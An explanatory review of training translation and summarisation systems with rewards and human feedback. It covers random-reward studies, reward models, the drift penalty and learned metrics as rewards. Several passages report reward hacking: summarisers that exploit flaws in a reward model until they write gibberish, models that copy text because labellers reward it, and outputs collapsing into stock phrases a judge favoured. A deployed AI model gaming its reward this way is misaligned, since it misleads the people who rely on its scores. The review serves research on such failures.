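If every translation earns a reward of 1, the network should learn nothing, because the policy gradient's updates average to zero. For example, if the network gives its most likely next word a probability of 0.95, it draws that word 95 percent of the time, and each draw raises the word's raw score by 0.05 times the step size. In the other 5 percent of cases, the score falls by 0.95 times the step size, so the rises and falls cancel on average.

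However, a network is seldom trained on the same sentence with the same preceding words more than a handful of times. In five draws, there is a 77 percent chance that it draws its most probable word every time, raising that word's probability at each step. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, because the network's probabilities form a sharper peak.

To find out how much of a real improvement this could explain, they trained a German–English network twice, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a constant reward of 1.

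| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 30.31 |
| BLEU as the reward | 30.73 |
| A reward of 1 for everything | 30.72 |

The uninformative reward produced almost exactly the same gain. The researchers grew more suspicious when they subtracted a constant to centre the rewards on zero and the network stopped learning. Centring normally speeds up learning, as it had in the Heidelberg experiments of 2017.

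### How far an unlikely word can rise

Policy gradient can only reinforce words that the network samples. A word with a probability of 0.001 in a given position has only a 3 percent chance of ever being sampled there if training goes through the text 30 times and samples one translation of each sentence each time.

Even when the network samples an unlikely word, that word's probability rises only slightly. Suppose the word is the best choice, with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 2, while the network's most probable word has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1. Thousands of other words share the remaining probability and earn no reward. With a step size of 0.1, sampling the best word once raises its probability to about 0.0013. By then, the network will probably have sampled and reinforced its most probable word hundreds of times.

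The average change in a word's raw score is proportional to

probability of the word × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward here is 0.602, so the favourite's score rises at a rate of 0.239 and the best word's at 0.0014. Because the favourite's score rises about 170 times as fast, the best word loses probability at first.

Choshen and colleagues simulated this process with a vocabulary of 30,715 words and starting probabilities from a real translation network. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the ten words that were initially most probable and 0 for all others. The best word became the most probable within 100,000 updates if it started in second place, but not if it started third or fourth. From lower positions, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, about as many as the researchers estimated real training involves. They also made learning easier by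 using a step size about a thousand times the usual one.

In their real network, the word in the reference translation already ranked first in about two thirds of positions. In about half of the rest, it ranked fourth or lower, so the simulation suggests that training would rarely correct these errors.

The simulation has an important limitation, because it treats each position separately. In a real network, rewarding a word in one sentence can also make it more probable in others. Still, the real network changed in a similar way, with more of the references' words ranked first, fewer ranked second, and little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. These counts probably overstate the number of errors, since they treat any word other than the reference's as wrong, even a good synonym.

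### The reply from Kiegeland and Kreutzer

Choshen and colleagues had taken the sentences for reward training from the same collection the network had already trained on with reference translations, so it had little left to learn from rewards. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) therefore compared two German–English networks. One had already trained on the TED talks used in the experiment, and the other on 3.9 million sentence pairs from other sources. Both then translated the talks and received BLEU scores as rewards. Kreutzer had helped develop some of the methods under criticism.

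| Training on the talks | BLEU, network that knew the talks | BLEU, network new to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| A reward of 1 for everything | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as the reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU minus the average of past rewards | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
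| Reference translations | – | 29.38 |

The network already trained on the talks gained at most 0.56 points, about as little as Choshen and colleagues' network. The other network gained between 2.27 and 6.73 points from informative rewards but nothing from the constant one, which made its translations worse during training. A smaller step size prevented the decline, but the gain was still only 0.09 points.

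The constant reward made the second network more confident but did not improve its translations. It more than doubled the average probability of the network's most likely words, a larger increase than any informative reward caused. It lowered the average probability of the words in the reference translations by 0.123, while BLEU rewards raised it by 0.095. Greater confidence therefore cannot explain the improvement in this experiment.

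Rescaling the scores or subtracting their average helped because, as in the earlier Heidelberg experiments, training could then make poor translations less probable.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also showed that unlikely words can move up the network's ranking. When they raised the temperature to 1.2 to make sampling more varied, more of the references' words left the lowest ranks. But this did not improve adaptation. For the network new to the talks, the higher temperature reduced the BLEU score from 22.62 to 21.58, while a temperature of 0.8 raised it to 23.82. The network apparently gained more from choosing among translations to which it already gave high probability than from exploring unlikely ones.

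Minimum risk training gave the best results, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not always maximise expected reward. In their counterexample, the method settles at an expected reward of 0.5605 when 0.5625 is possible, so the theoretical fault can reduce the reward only slightly. A practical drawback is that people would have to rate five translations of every sentence.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree with the critique that these methods would fail if they started from an untrained network, and that improvements vanish when the model has little new to learn from the feedback. Their experiment used accurate BLEU scores as rewards, on a training set of about 159,000 sentences, so it does not show that the methods would work with people's ratings.

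### Random rewards for language models

The dispute returned in 2025 with language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. A program checks each final answer and rewards the model for correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with a coin toss. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a test of 500 problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

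Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. The model could not run the code, but its answers were more accurate when they included it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4 percent without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompts alone can achieve.

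Shao and colleagues think the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced this habit because it limits how much each word's probability can grow in one round. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but a word at 0.001 can only reach 0.0012. When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two algorithms without such a limit left performance unchanged under random rewards, while GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another.

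These results resemble the peakiness effect, and Shao and colleagues cite Choshen's paper among earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. But random rewards nearly always failed on the other model families they tried, Llama and OLMo. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains mainly to test problems that had leaked into its original training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best.

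Memorised problems may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such gains in other models, including a Llama model. Chen, Li and colleagues dispute that the limit on probabilities explains the gains. They also found that making a model more confident is not enough to improve it, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found in translation.

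Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains on newly generated problems too. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from slightly later in its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version wrote the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The outcome also depended heavily on chance. When the earlier version wrote the answers, the later one reached 80 percent in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points.

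Choshen and colleagues were therefore right that scores can rise without useful rewards, especially if a model is already close to doing the task well. *Mirage or Method?* likewise finds that such results depend mainly on a model's existing ability at the task. This evidence comes from mathematics rather than translation, and it does not support the stronger claim that rewards make no difference.

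### Checking whether ratings helped

To show that people's ratings improved a translation system, a study must also train the system on uninformative ratings under the same conditions and find a smaller gain. The difference between the two gains measures how much the content of the ratings helped. In Choshen and colleagues' experiment, BLEU rewards added 0.42 points and constant rewards added 0.41, so the content of the rewards accounted for 0.01 points. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment with a network that had not already been trained on the talks, the content of the rewards accounted for the whole gain.

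A constant reward is a poor test for methods that subtract the average reward, because the difference is always zero and the network doesn't change. Shuffling the ratings among the translations is a better test, because it keeps the same mix of high and low rewards and removes only their connection to quality. By shuffling the ratings, the eBay researchers discovered that their network had learned nothing useful from shoppers' star ratings.

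Researchers also need to know how much a system would improve by training on its own translations without any ratings. In a simulation in Kreutzer's thesis, this raised BLEU from 24.84 to 25.33, compared with 25.10 for marking errors and 25.60 for reference translations. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment, training without ratings gained at most 0.1 points. The benefit varies so much that researchers can't assume it will be negligible in a new experiment.

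The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a standard check. Researchers could apply it to current translation models trained with learned metrics as rewards. The results of Oertell and of Mao suggest repeating the check several times, since performance can rise or fall by chance in a single run with random rewards.

Ratings can pass this test even if many of them are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of mathematical questions. The model's accuracy still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent when all the rewards were correct. When half the rewards were reversed, so that they carried no information about correctness, the model did not learn.

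Errors that a system can learn to exploit do more damage than random ones. In another experiment in the survey, the rewards came from a language model that tended to approve answers that began with stock phrases. After training on these rewards, 94 percent of the system's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

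## Summaries trained on human judgements

Anyone who can read an article can check a summary of it. This avoids one of the main difficulties of learning from users' judgements of translations, which is that people who need a translation usually cannot read the original. From 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and at OpenAI trained summarisation systems on human judgements of summaries, mostly comparisons. OpenAI also had large pretrained language models and labellers whom it paid and monitored over long periods, both of which the translation studies had lacked.

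### Choosing which summaries to compare

Heidelberg's pairwise method had needed more than 100,000 comparisons, even from a simulated user who never made a mistake. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) tried to use only 10 or 100. Their program builds a 100-word summary of about ten news articles on one topic by picking sentences from them, and it learns from scratch for each topic.

The researchers thought the Heidelberg method wasted comparisons. It favours pairs in which one output seems much better than the other, so it quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but is slow to find the best one. It also uses each comparison for only one update.

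APRIL instead fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the user's answers so far and uses it to rank the candidate summaries. A summary's place in the ranking becomes its reward. The program can then train for 5,000 rounds of building summaries without asking the user more questions.

To choose its questions, APRIL draws 10,000 candidate summaries at random. After each answer, it estimates how likely each candidate is to be the best one:

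estimate = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The score comes from the Bradley–Terry model. APRIL uses uncertainty sampling, which means it requests feedback on the candidates whose estimates are closest to 0.5. A candidate with a score of 0 has an estimate of exactly 0.5, so APRIL is likely to choose it. Candidates with scores of 2 and −3 have estimates of 0.88 and 0.05, and APRIL passes over them because their quality is already fairly clear.

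The table shows how well the resulting rankings correlated with the simulated user's true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The rankings also drew on a ready-made formula for judging summaries, which had a correlation of 0.304 on its own.

| How the program chose pairs | 10 perfect answers | 100 perfect answers | 100 very noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.310 | 0.377 | 0.309 |
| Large difference in quality (Heidelberg) | 0.353 | 0.490 | 0.330 |
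| Greatest uncertainty (APRIL) | 0.370 | 0.587 | 0.331 |

Uncertainty sampling lost its advantage when the simulated user's answers were very noisy. This user was more likely to choose the worse summary when the two were similar in quality, and the Heidelberg method tends to avoid such pairs.

All the feedback that trained APRIL was simulated. A program scored summaries by their overlap with hidden reference summaries, using the ROUGE measure, and chose the summary with the higher score. In some experiments, its choices included deliberate errors. With ten error-free answers per topic, APRIL reached a ROUGE score of 0.410 on one set of 50 topics, compared with 0.392 for the Heidelberg method after 100 answers and 0.372 without any feedback.

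Seven people then compared finished summaries from the two methods on three topics, and all of them preferred APRIL's every time. But both methods had learned from the simulated user, so these people only evaluated the results. The later *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) reports that APRIL also did better than the earlier method in experiments with real users, who could easily give reliable preferences.

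### Replacing ROUGE with a reward model

Other summarisation researchers were using ROUGE directly as a reward. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested whether ROUGE was good enough for this. They used ratings another group had collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had one reference summary and four from different systems. Five crowd workers had rated each summary's overall quality from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

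ROUGE is fairly reliable for ranking whole systems, because its errors tend to cancel out over many articles. A reinforcement learner, however, gets a reward for each individual summary, and at that level the correlation between ROUGE and the workers' ratings was only 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two for its article. About 60 percent of the summaries that counted as good by ROUGE did not meet this standard.

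Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that takes an article and a summary as input and needs no reference summary. They passed both texts through BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, and trained a small network to turn BERT's output into a score. They tried both Heidelberg training methods, one using ratings and the other preferences, but derived the preferences by comparing the ratings of summaries of the same article.

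| Source of the score | Correlation with ratings | Share of its "good" summaries that were good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (overlap of word pairs) | 0.259 | 41% |
| Best reward model without BERT | 0.396 | 50% |
| BERT, trained on ratings | 0.487 | 54% |
| BERT, trained on preferences | 0.505 | 56% |

Using BERT made much more difference than the choice between training on preferences and training on ratings. Preferences worked slightly better here, whereas ratings had worked better in the Heidelberg translation study. But both methods used the same human judgements, so the result does not show whether researchers should ask people for preferences or ratings.

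To test the reward model, the researchers used it in place of ROUGE to train an existing system that picks sentences from an article and rephrases them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.20 with the reward model and 1.75 with ROUGE. The new summary received the higher rating for 75 percent of the articles and the old one for 15 percent, though the new summaries had lower ROUGE scores. Part of the improvement may have come from another change, which made the new version stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. Two of its summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with six before.

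In another test, five people rated summaries made up entirely of sentences copied from 30 articles. A system trained with the reward model averaged 2.52, and two systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The systems differed in more than their rewards. For example, the one trained with the reward model received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, where news writers usually put the main facts.

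### Starting from a pretrained language model

In the same month, OpenAI published a more general method. The translation systems in earlier studies had learned their task from reference translations before they received any ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instead started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights trained to predict the next word on web pages. It could already write fluent English and produce rough summaries when a text ended with "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read".

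The researchers had GPT-2 write four outputs for each input and asked a labeller to choose the best. Offering four outputs made better use of the labeller's time than offering two, because reading the input took effort. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers' standards drifted as the model improved, and careless workers could avoid being caught by giving nearly everything a 7 or 8. Scale AI supplied the labellers and removed those who did badly on test questions with known answers.

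The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 that produced a score instead of text. Its training extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

probability of choosing A = exp(score of A) / sum of exp(score) over all four

If A scores 1 and the others score 0, 0 and −1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.53. The reward model learned only from people's choices, whereas the Heidelberg reward models had also needed 90,000 automatic scores. GPT-2's earlier training on text probably made this possible.

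The researchers then trained the language model with PPO, a policy gradient method. The reward model scored about two million outputs in each training run, far more than people could have judged.

### The penalty for drifting

A language model trained only to please the reward model may find outputs that score well but make no sense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

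R = r − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for output *y*, π is the probability of *y* under the model in training, and ρ is its probability under the original model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. They took the idea from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 for a network that wrote music.

Suppose the reward model gives a sensible summary a score of 1.5 and a garbled one 2.0. Suppose also that training has made the sensible summary 20 times as probable as before, and the garbled one ten million times as probable. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 3.0 and 16.1. The table shows the penalised rewards for the two values of β the researchers used for summarising news and Reddit posts.

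| Summary | Score | Logarithm of the ratio | Reward, β = 0.1 (news) | Reward, β = 0.03 (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Garbled | 2.0 | 16.1 | 0.39 | 1.52 |

The sensible summary has the higher reward with the stronger penalty, but training would still favour the garbled summary with the weaker one. The penalty therefore helps only if β is large enough.

The policy with the highest average penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to

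ρ(y | x) × exp(r / β)

If two summaries are equally probable at first and have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the higher-scoring one ends up with a probability of 0.88 when β is 0.1, but only 0.55 when β is 1. Raising β keeps the policy closer to the original model and its outputs more varied, but makes it favour high-scoring outputs less. An output that the original model would never write has a probability of zero, whatever its score.

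When the researchers removed the penalty in an experiment with an automatic reward for positive sentiment, the model wrote lines such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

### Style and summarisation at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in either a positive or a descriptive style. Labellers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. Each task used about 5,000 choices. Labellers then compared the trained models with the original on 1,024 new passages and preferred the trained model's continuations for 88 percent of passages in the positive task and 86 percent in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 brought no clear improvement.

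Human choices also gave better results than an automatic substitute. The researchers trained another model on scores from a program that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices for 77 percent of the passages.

One programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce text that would get the lowest ratings. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it was given. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only afterwards.

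Summarisation required far more feedback. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for summarising news articles and another 60,000 for summarising Reddit posts. They kept asking for new choices during training and retrained the reward model 19 times, so that it learned from the summaries the language model was currently writing. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting summaries 64 percent of the time to those from a model trained only on the original model's outputs, although the paper's introduction gives 71 percent.

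In the final results, labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries for 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which it did 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. The copying was somewhat selective. Its summaries began with the first three words of the Reddit post 28 percent of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

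The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the original did not support:

| Model | Sentences copied whole, Reddit / news | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | – | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training | – | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human choices | 71% / 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human choices | 6% / 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

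Copying from the text was an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to reject summaries with information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. But accuracy alone cannot explain why labellers so often rejected the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers saved time by checking whether sentences came straight from the text. Two researchers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries about 60 percent of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time.

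Scale AI's labellers also judged the final comparisons, using the same instructions as in training. High preference rates therefore showed that the model had learned what these labellers rewarded, but not that its summaries were good. Unlike eBay's shoppers, OpenAI's labellers were consistent enough to train a model, but the model learned to write summaries that were not quite what the researchers wanted.

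### Closer work with labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, focused on improving the human judgements. They switched from collecting judgements continuously during training to sending labellers large batches of comparisons, which left time to check the work between training rounds.

Labellers first went through paid training on summaries that the researchers had already judged, and only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could continue. They earned an hourly wage, so they gained no extra pay by hurrying. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. Between 10 and 20 percent of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which helped the researchers spot poor work and dismiss the weakest labellers.

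The labelling task also changed. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that might be hard to notice after reading it. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

In one test, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent. Judging summaries was still difficult, but the labellers now seemed to apply the researchers' standards. In the training data, combining three people's answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the researchers usually collected only one answer per comparison so that they could cover more summaries. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve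 the reward model, although similar filtering had greatly increased agreement in the Heidelberg study.

### Better summaries of Reddit posts

The training material came from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers avoided training on news articles because copying the opening sentences worked too well as a summary.

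They used models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion weights. They first trained each model to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, so the penalty for drifting now measured distance from this supervised model. The full set of human judgements contained 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of work, whereas the Heidelberg researchers had collected judgements of only 800 translations.

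Labellers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries about 70 percent of the time, or about 65 percent after the researchers adjusted for the summaries' greater length. Labellers gave 45 percent of this model's summaries the top score of 7, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the Reddit users. The feedback-trained model also copied slightly less from the posts than the supervised model did, so it did not repeat the earlier failure.

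The reference summaries were not especially hard to beat, because Reddit users had written them casually for their own posts. The comparison with supervised training was also uneven, because only the model trained on human feedback had benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling. The supervised model might also have improved if people had spent the same hours writing excellent summaries, but the researchers considered this test too expensive.

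The training on Reddit posts also improved summaries of news. Labellers rated news summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised training on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
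| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The first three models in the table each have 6.7 billion weights. The one trained on Reddit feedback performed nearly as well as the one trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. This is encouraging compared with translation, where systems often needed training on the new kind of text.

Labellers still preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. This time the researchers examined 20 articles for which that preference was strong, and found most of the judgements reasonable. In 13 cases the reference summary left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10 cases it included information that was not in the article. A model trained on reference summaries learns to reproduce such faults.

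### Optimising the reward model too far

The reward model of the larger summariser agreed with labellers about as often as labellers agreed with one another. It was sensitive to important details, and scored a correct summary above one that swapped people's roles 97 percent of the time. But it also favoured longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version above the original less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred the new version about 76 percent of the time.

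Training can exploit such faults, so Stiennon and colleagues tested how far this could go. They trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Moderate training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

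The researchers measured how far each model had drifted from the supervised model by the average logarithm in the penalty formula, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was 14 for their final 6.7-billion-weight model. A summary whose logarithm is 14 is about 1.2 million times as probable under that model as under the supervised one. For the most heavily optimised model, the divergence was about 250. That model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and many of its summaries ended with "pls halp". Its summaries still conveyed the rough subject of each post, but in a bizarre style that the reward model scored highly.

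The image captioner that produced full stops had shown that a reward model can fail completely. OpenAI's experiment showed that optimising against a reward model can improve summaries up to a point and then make them worse, and that finding this point requires new human judgements. Translation researchers later had the same problem with learned metrics.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with a reward model by having a supervised model write *N* summaries of each post and keeping the one that scored highest on each measure, without further training. This method moves the output away from the original model by log *N* − (N − 1)/N, which is only 3.2 for 64 summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller *N* with ROUGE than with the reward model, and people liked ROUGE's best result much less. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences in about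 57 percent of comparisons between the supervised models' summaries, but in only about 50 percent, no better than chance, for those of the larger model trained on feedback.

### Summarising whole books

A person can compare two summaries of a Reddit post in minutes, but would need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided the need to read whole books by dividing the task. Their model summarised passages of about 600 tokens, of which an average book had about 200. It then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together and summarised the result, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some of the story so far.

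Labellers wrote or compared summaries of one section at a time, using only the text the model had received. The researchers estimated that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if labellers had read the entire book. The largest model was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, more than 200 times as many as the GPT-2 model of 2019.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. Their average rating was well below that of the human summaries, but significantly above that of summaries from a supervised model of the same size.

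Wu and colleagues also made the comparison that had been too expensive in 2020. They had the same trained labellers write summaries of short passages and judge pairs of summaries. Judging a pair took a third as long as writing a summary.

| Training data | Result on short passages |
|---|---|
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About the same as 10,000 written summaries |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | Significantly better than 20,000 written summaries |

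In the second row, the comparisons also saved a third of the labellers' time. This supports the old argument that judging takes less time than writing, which the early translation papers included no timings to test. It also suggests that comparisons are most valuable once a model has learned the basics from examples. The experiment used a model with 6 billion weights and only short passages, so the advantage may differ for other tasks.

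Dividing a book into passages created new errors. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The passage alone does not make this clear, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. Hints of growing love or resentment could also disappear because no single hint was important enough to include in a passage's summary. The final summaries often read like lists of events.

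Labellers can also miss such errors. If a passage summary reports a proposal that never happened, a labeller at the next level, who sees only that summary, has no reason to object when the model repeats it. The final summaries scored much lower than the individual steps because they contained mistakes from every level. Training on all levels produced results no better than training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary, and the last model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

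## Translation metrics trained on human ratings and used as rewards

OpenAI had to pay labellers for the comparisons that trained its summarisers, but translation researchers already had a growing stock of human judgements. WMT, the field's main evaluation campaign, collects and publishes ratings of competing systems every year. Researchers used these ratings to train metrics that predict how a person would score a translation. The best known are COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and Google's MetricX. Researchers first used these metrics to compare finished systems, and from about 2023 also used them as reward models.

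### From yearly ratings to a learned metric

WMT has collected ratings in two main ways. In direct assessment, annotators score a whole translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error with its type and severity, and a formula adds up the errors. With the usual weights, most minor errors add 1 point and most major errors add 5, up to a maximum of 25. BLEU had given "No thunderstorm over the capital" and "Severe thunderstorm over the capital" the same score, but MQM would give the first a 5, for one major error, and the second a perfect 0.

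In 2025 WMT used Error Span Annotation, which combines the two methods, for most languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists between 6,500 and 8,700 scores for each of 14 language pairs, or about 106,000 in all. Many of the scores are for passages of around 100 words.

A version of MetricX that Google used in 2026 can take the source, the translation and a reference translation as input. It scores the translation from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), the same range as MQM. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and human scores, as it did for the Heidelberg reward model trained on ratings. COMET is trained similarly, but higher COMET scores are better.

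MetricX can also score a translation from the source text alone, without a reference, so it can score any new translation of any text. RYPT, the metric from 2009, could only reuse or extend answers people had given about particular phrases.

Such a metric does the same job as a reward model, although different groups of researchers developed the two. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, on a benchmark for reward models. The task was to identify which of two translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi was older and much smaller than the two best models previously tested, but it did about as well as they did on German and better on Chinese.

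### Reinforcement learning with several metrics

A translation task, unlike a mathematical problem, has no single correct answer that a program could check. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) therefore trains a language model with a reward that combines a simple check of the output's format with scores from translation metrics.

Google went further with TranslateGemma, a family of translation models based on its general language model Gemma 3. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), supervised training came first, followed by reinforcement learning with five sources of reward:

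- MetricX without a reference
- AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 trained on WMT's error annotations from 2020 to 2023, which marks errors in a translation
- a language model that marks phrases a native speaker would not use
- chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a reference
- a general reward model that covers other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions

The two models that mark passages help with credit assignment. Suppose MetricX rates "Heavy thunderstorm about the capital" slightly above average, giving every word an advantage of 0.2. If AutoMQM marks "about" as an error with a penalty of 1, that word's advantage falls to −0.8. Training then makes "about" less probable and the other words more probable. Map users and translation students supplied this kind of detail by hand in earlier studies, but AutoMQM can supply it for every translation the system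 samples.

### Filtering and retraining

A simpler way to use a metric is to select training examples with it. In 2023 Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind called ReST (reinforced self-training). The current system generates many translations of each source sentence, and a reference-free metric scores them. The system then trains on the translations that score above a threshold, as if they were references. The threshold is then raised, and the system trains again on the smaller set that remains. After several rounds, the improved system generates a new collection and the cycle repeats.

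If a system's translations of a sentence score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it trains on the last two when the threshold is 0.6 and only on the last when the threshold is 0.8. The system reuses one collection of translations for several rounds of training, whereas policy gradient methods normally need new samples throughout.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used a similar method called RAFT. In each round, the system wrote eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences and trained only on the translation of each sentence that the metric scored highest. RAFT therefore keeps a translation even for a hard sentence, whose translations might all score below a fixed threshold. The "human feedback" in the paper's title means the old ratings used to train the metrics.

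The best version of RAFT used about 10,000 untranslated sentences to improve translation for language pairs such as Ukrainian and Czech. Further supervised training on up to three million sentence pairs collected from the web did not consistently improve translation, perhaps because many of the pairs were poor. He and colleagues suspect that RAFT brings out an ability the model already has, since it trains the model only on its own translations. Choshen and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about reinforcement learning.

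### Training on preferred and rejected translations

RAFT ignores the translations it does not select. Contrastive preference optimisation, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also teaches a model what to avoid. Each training example consists of a source text, a preferred translation and a rejected one. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)]) − log p(preferred)

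Here p is the probability the translation model assigns to a translation, given the source, and β is a positive number that scales the difference. The Bradley–Terry model uses the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) to turn a difference between scores into a probability. The translation model's own log-probabilities serve as the scores, so training needs no separate reward model.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred translation starts out 148 times less probable than the rejected one. The difference between their log-probabilities is −5, σ is 0.38, and the first part of the loss is 0.97. If training makes the preferred translation 148 times more probable than the rejected one, the first part falls to 0.47.

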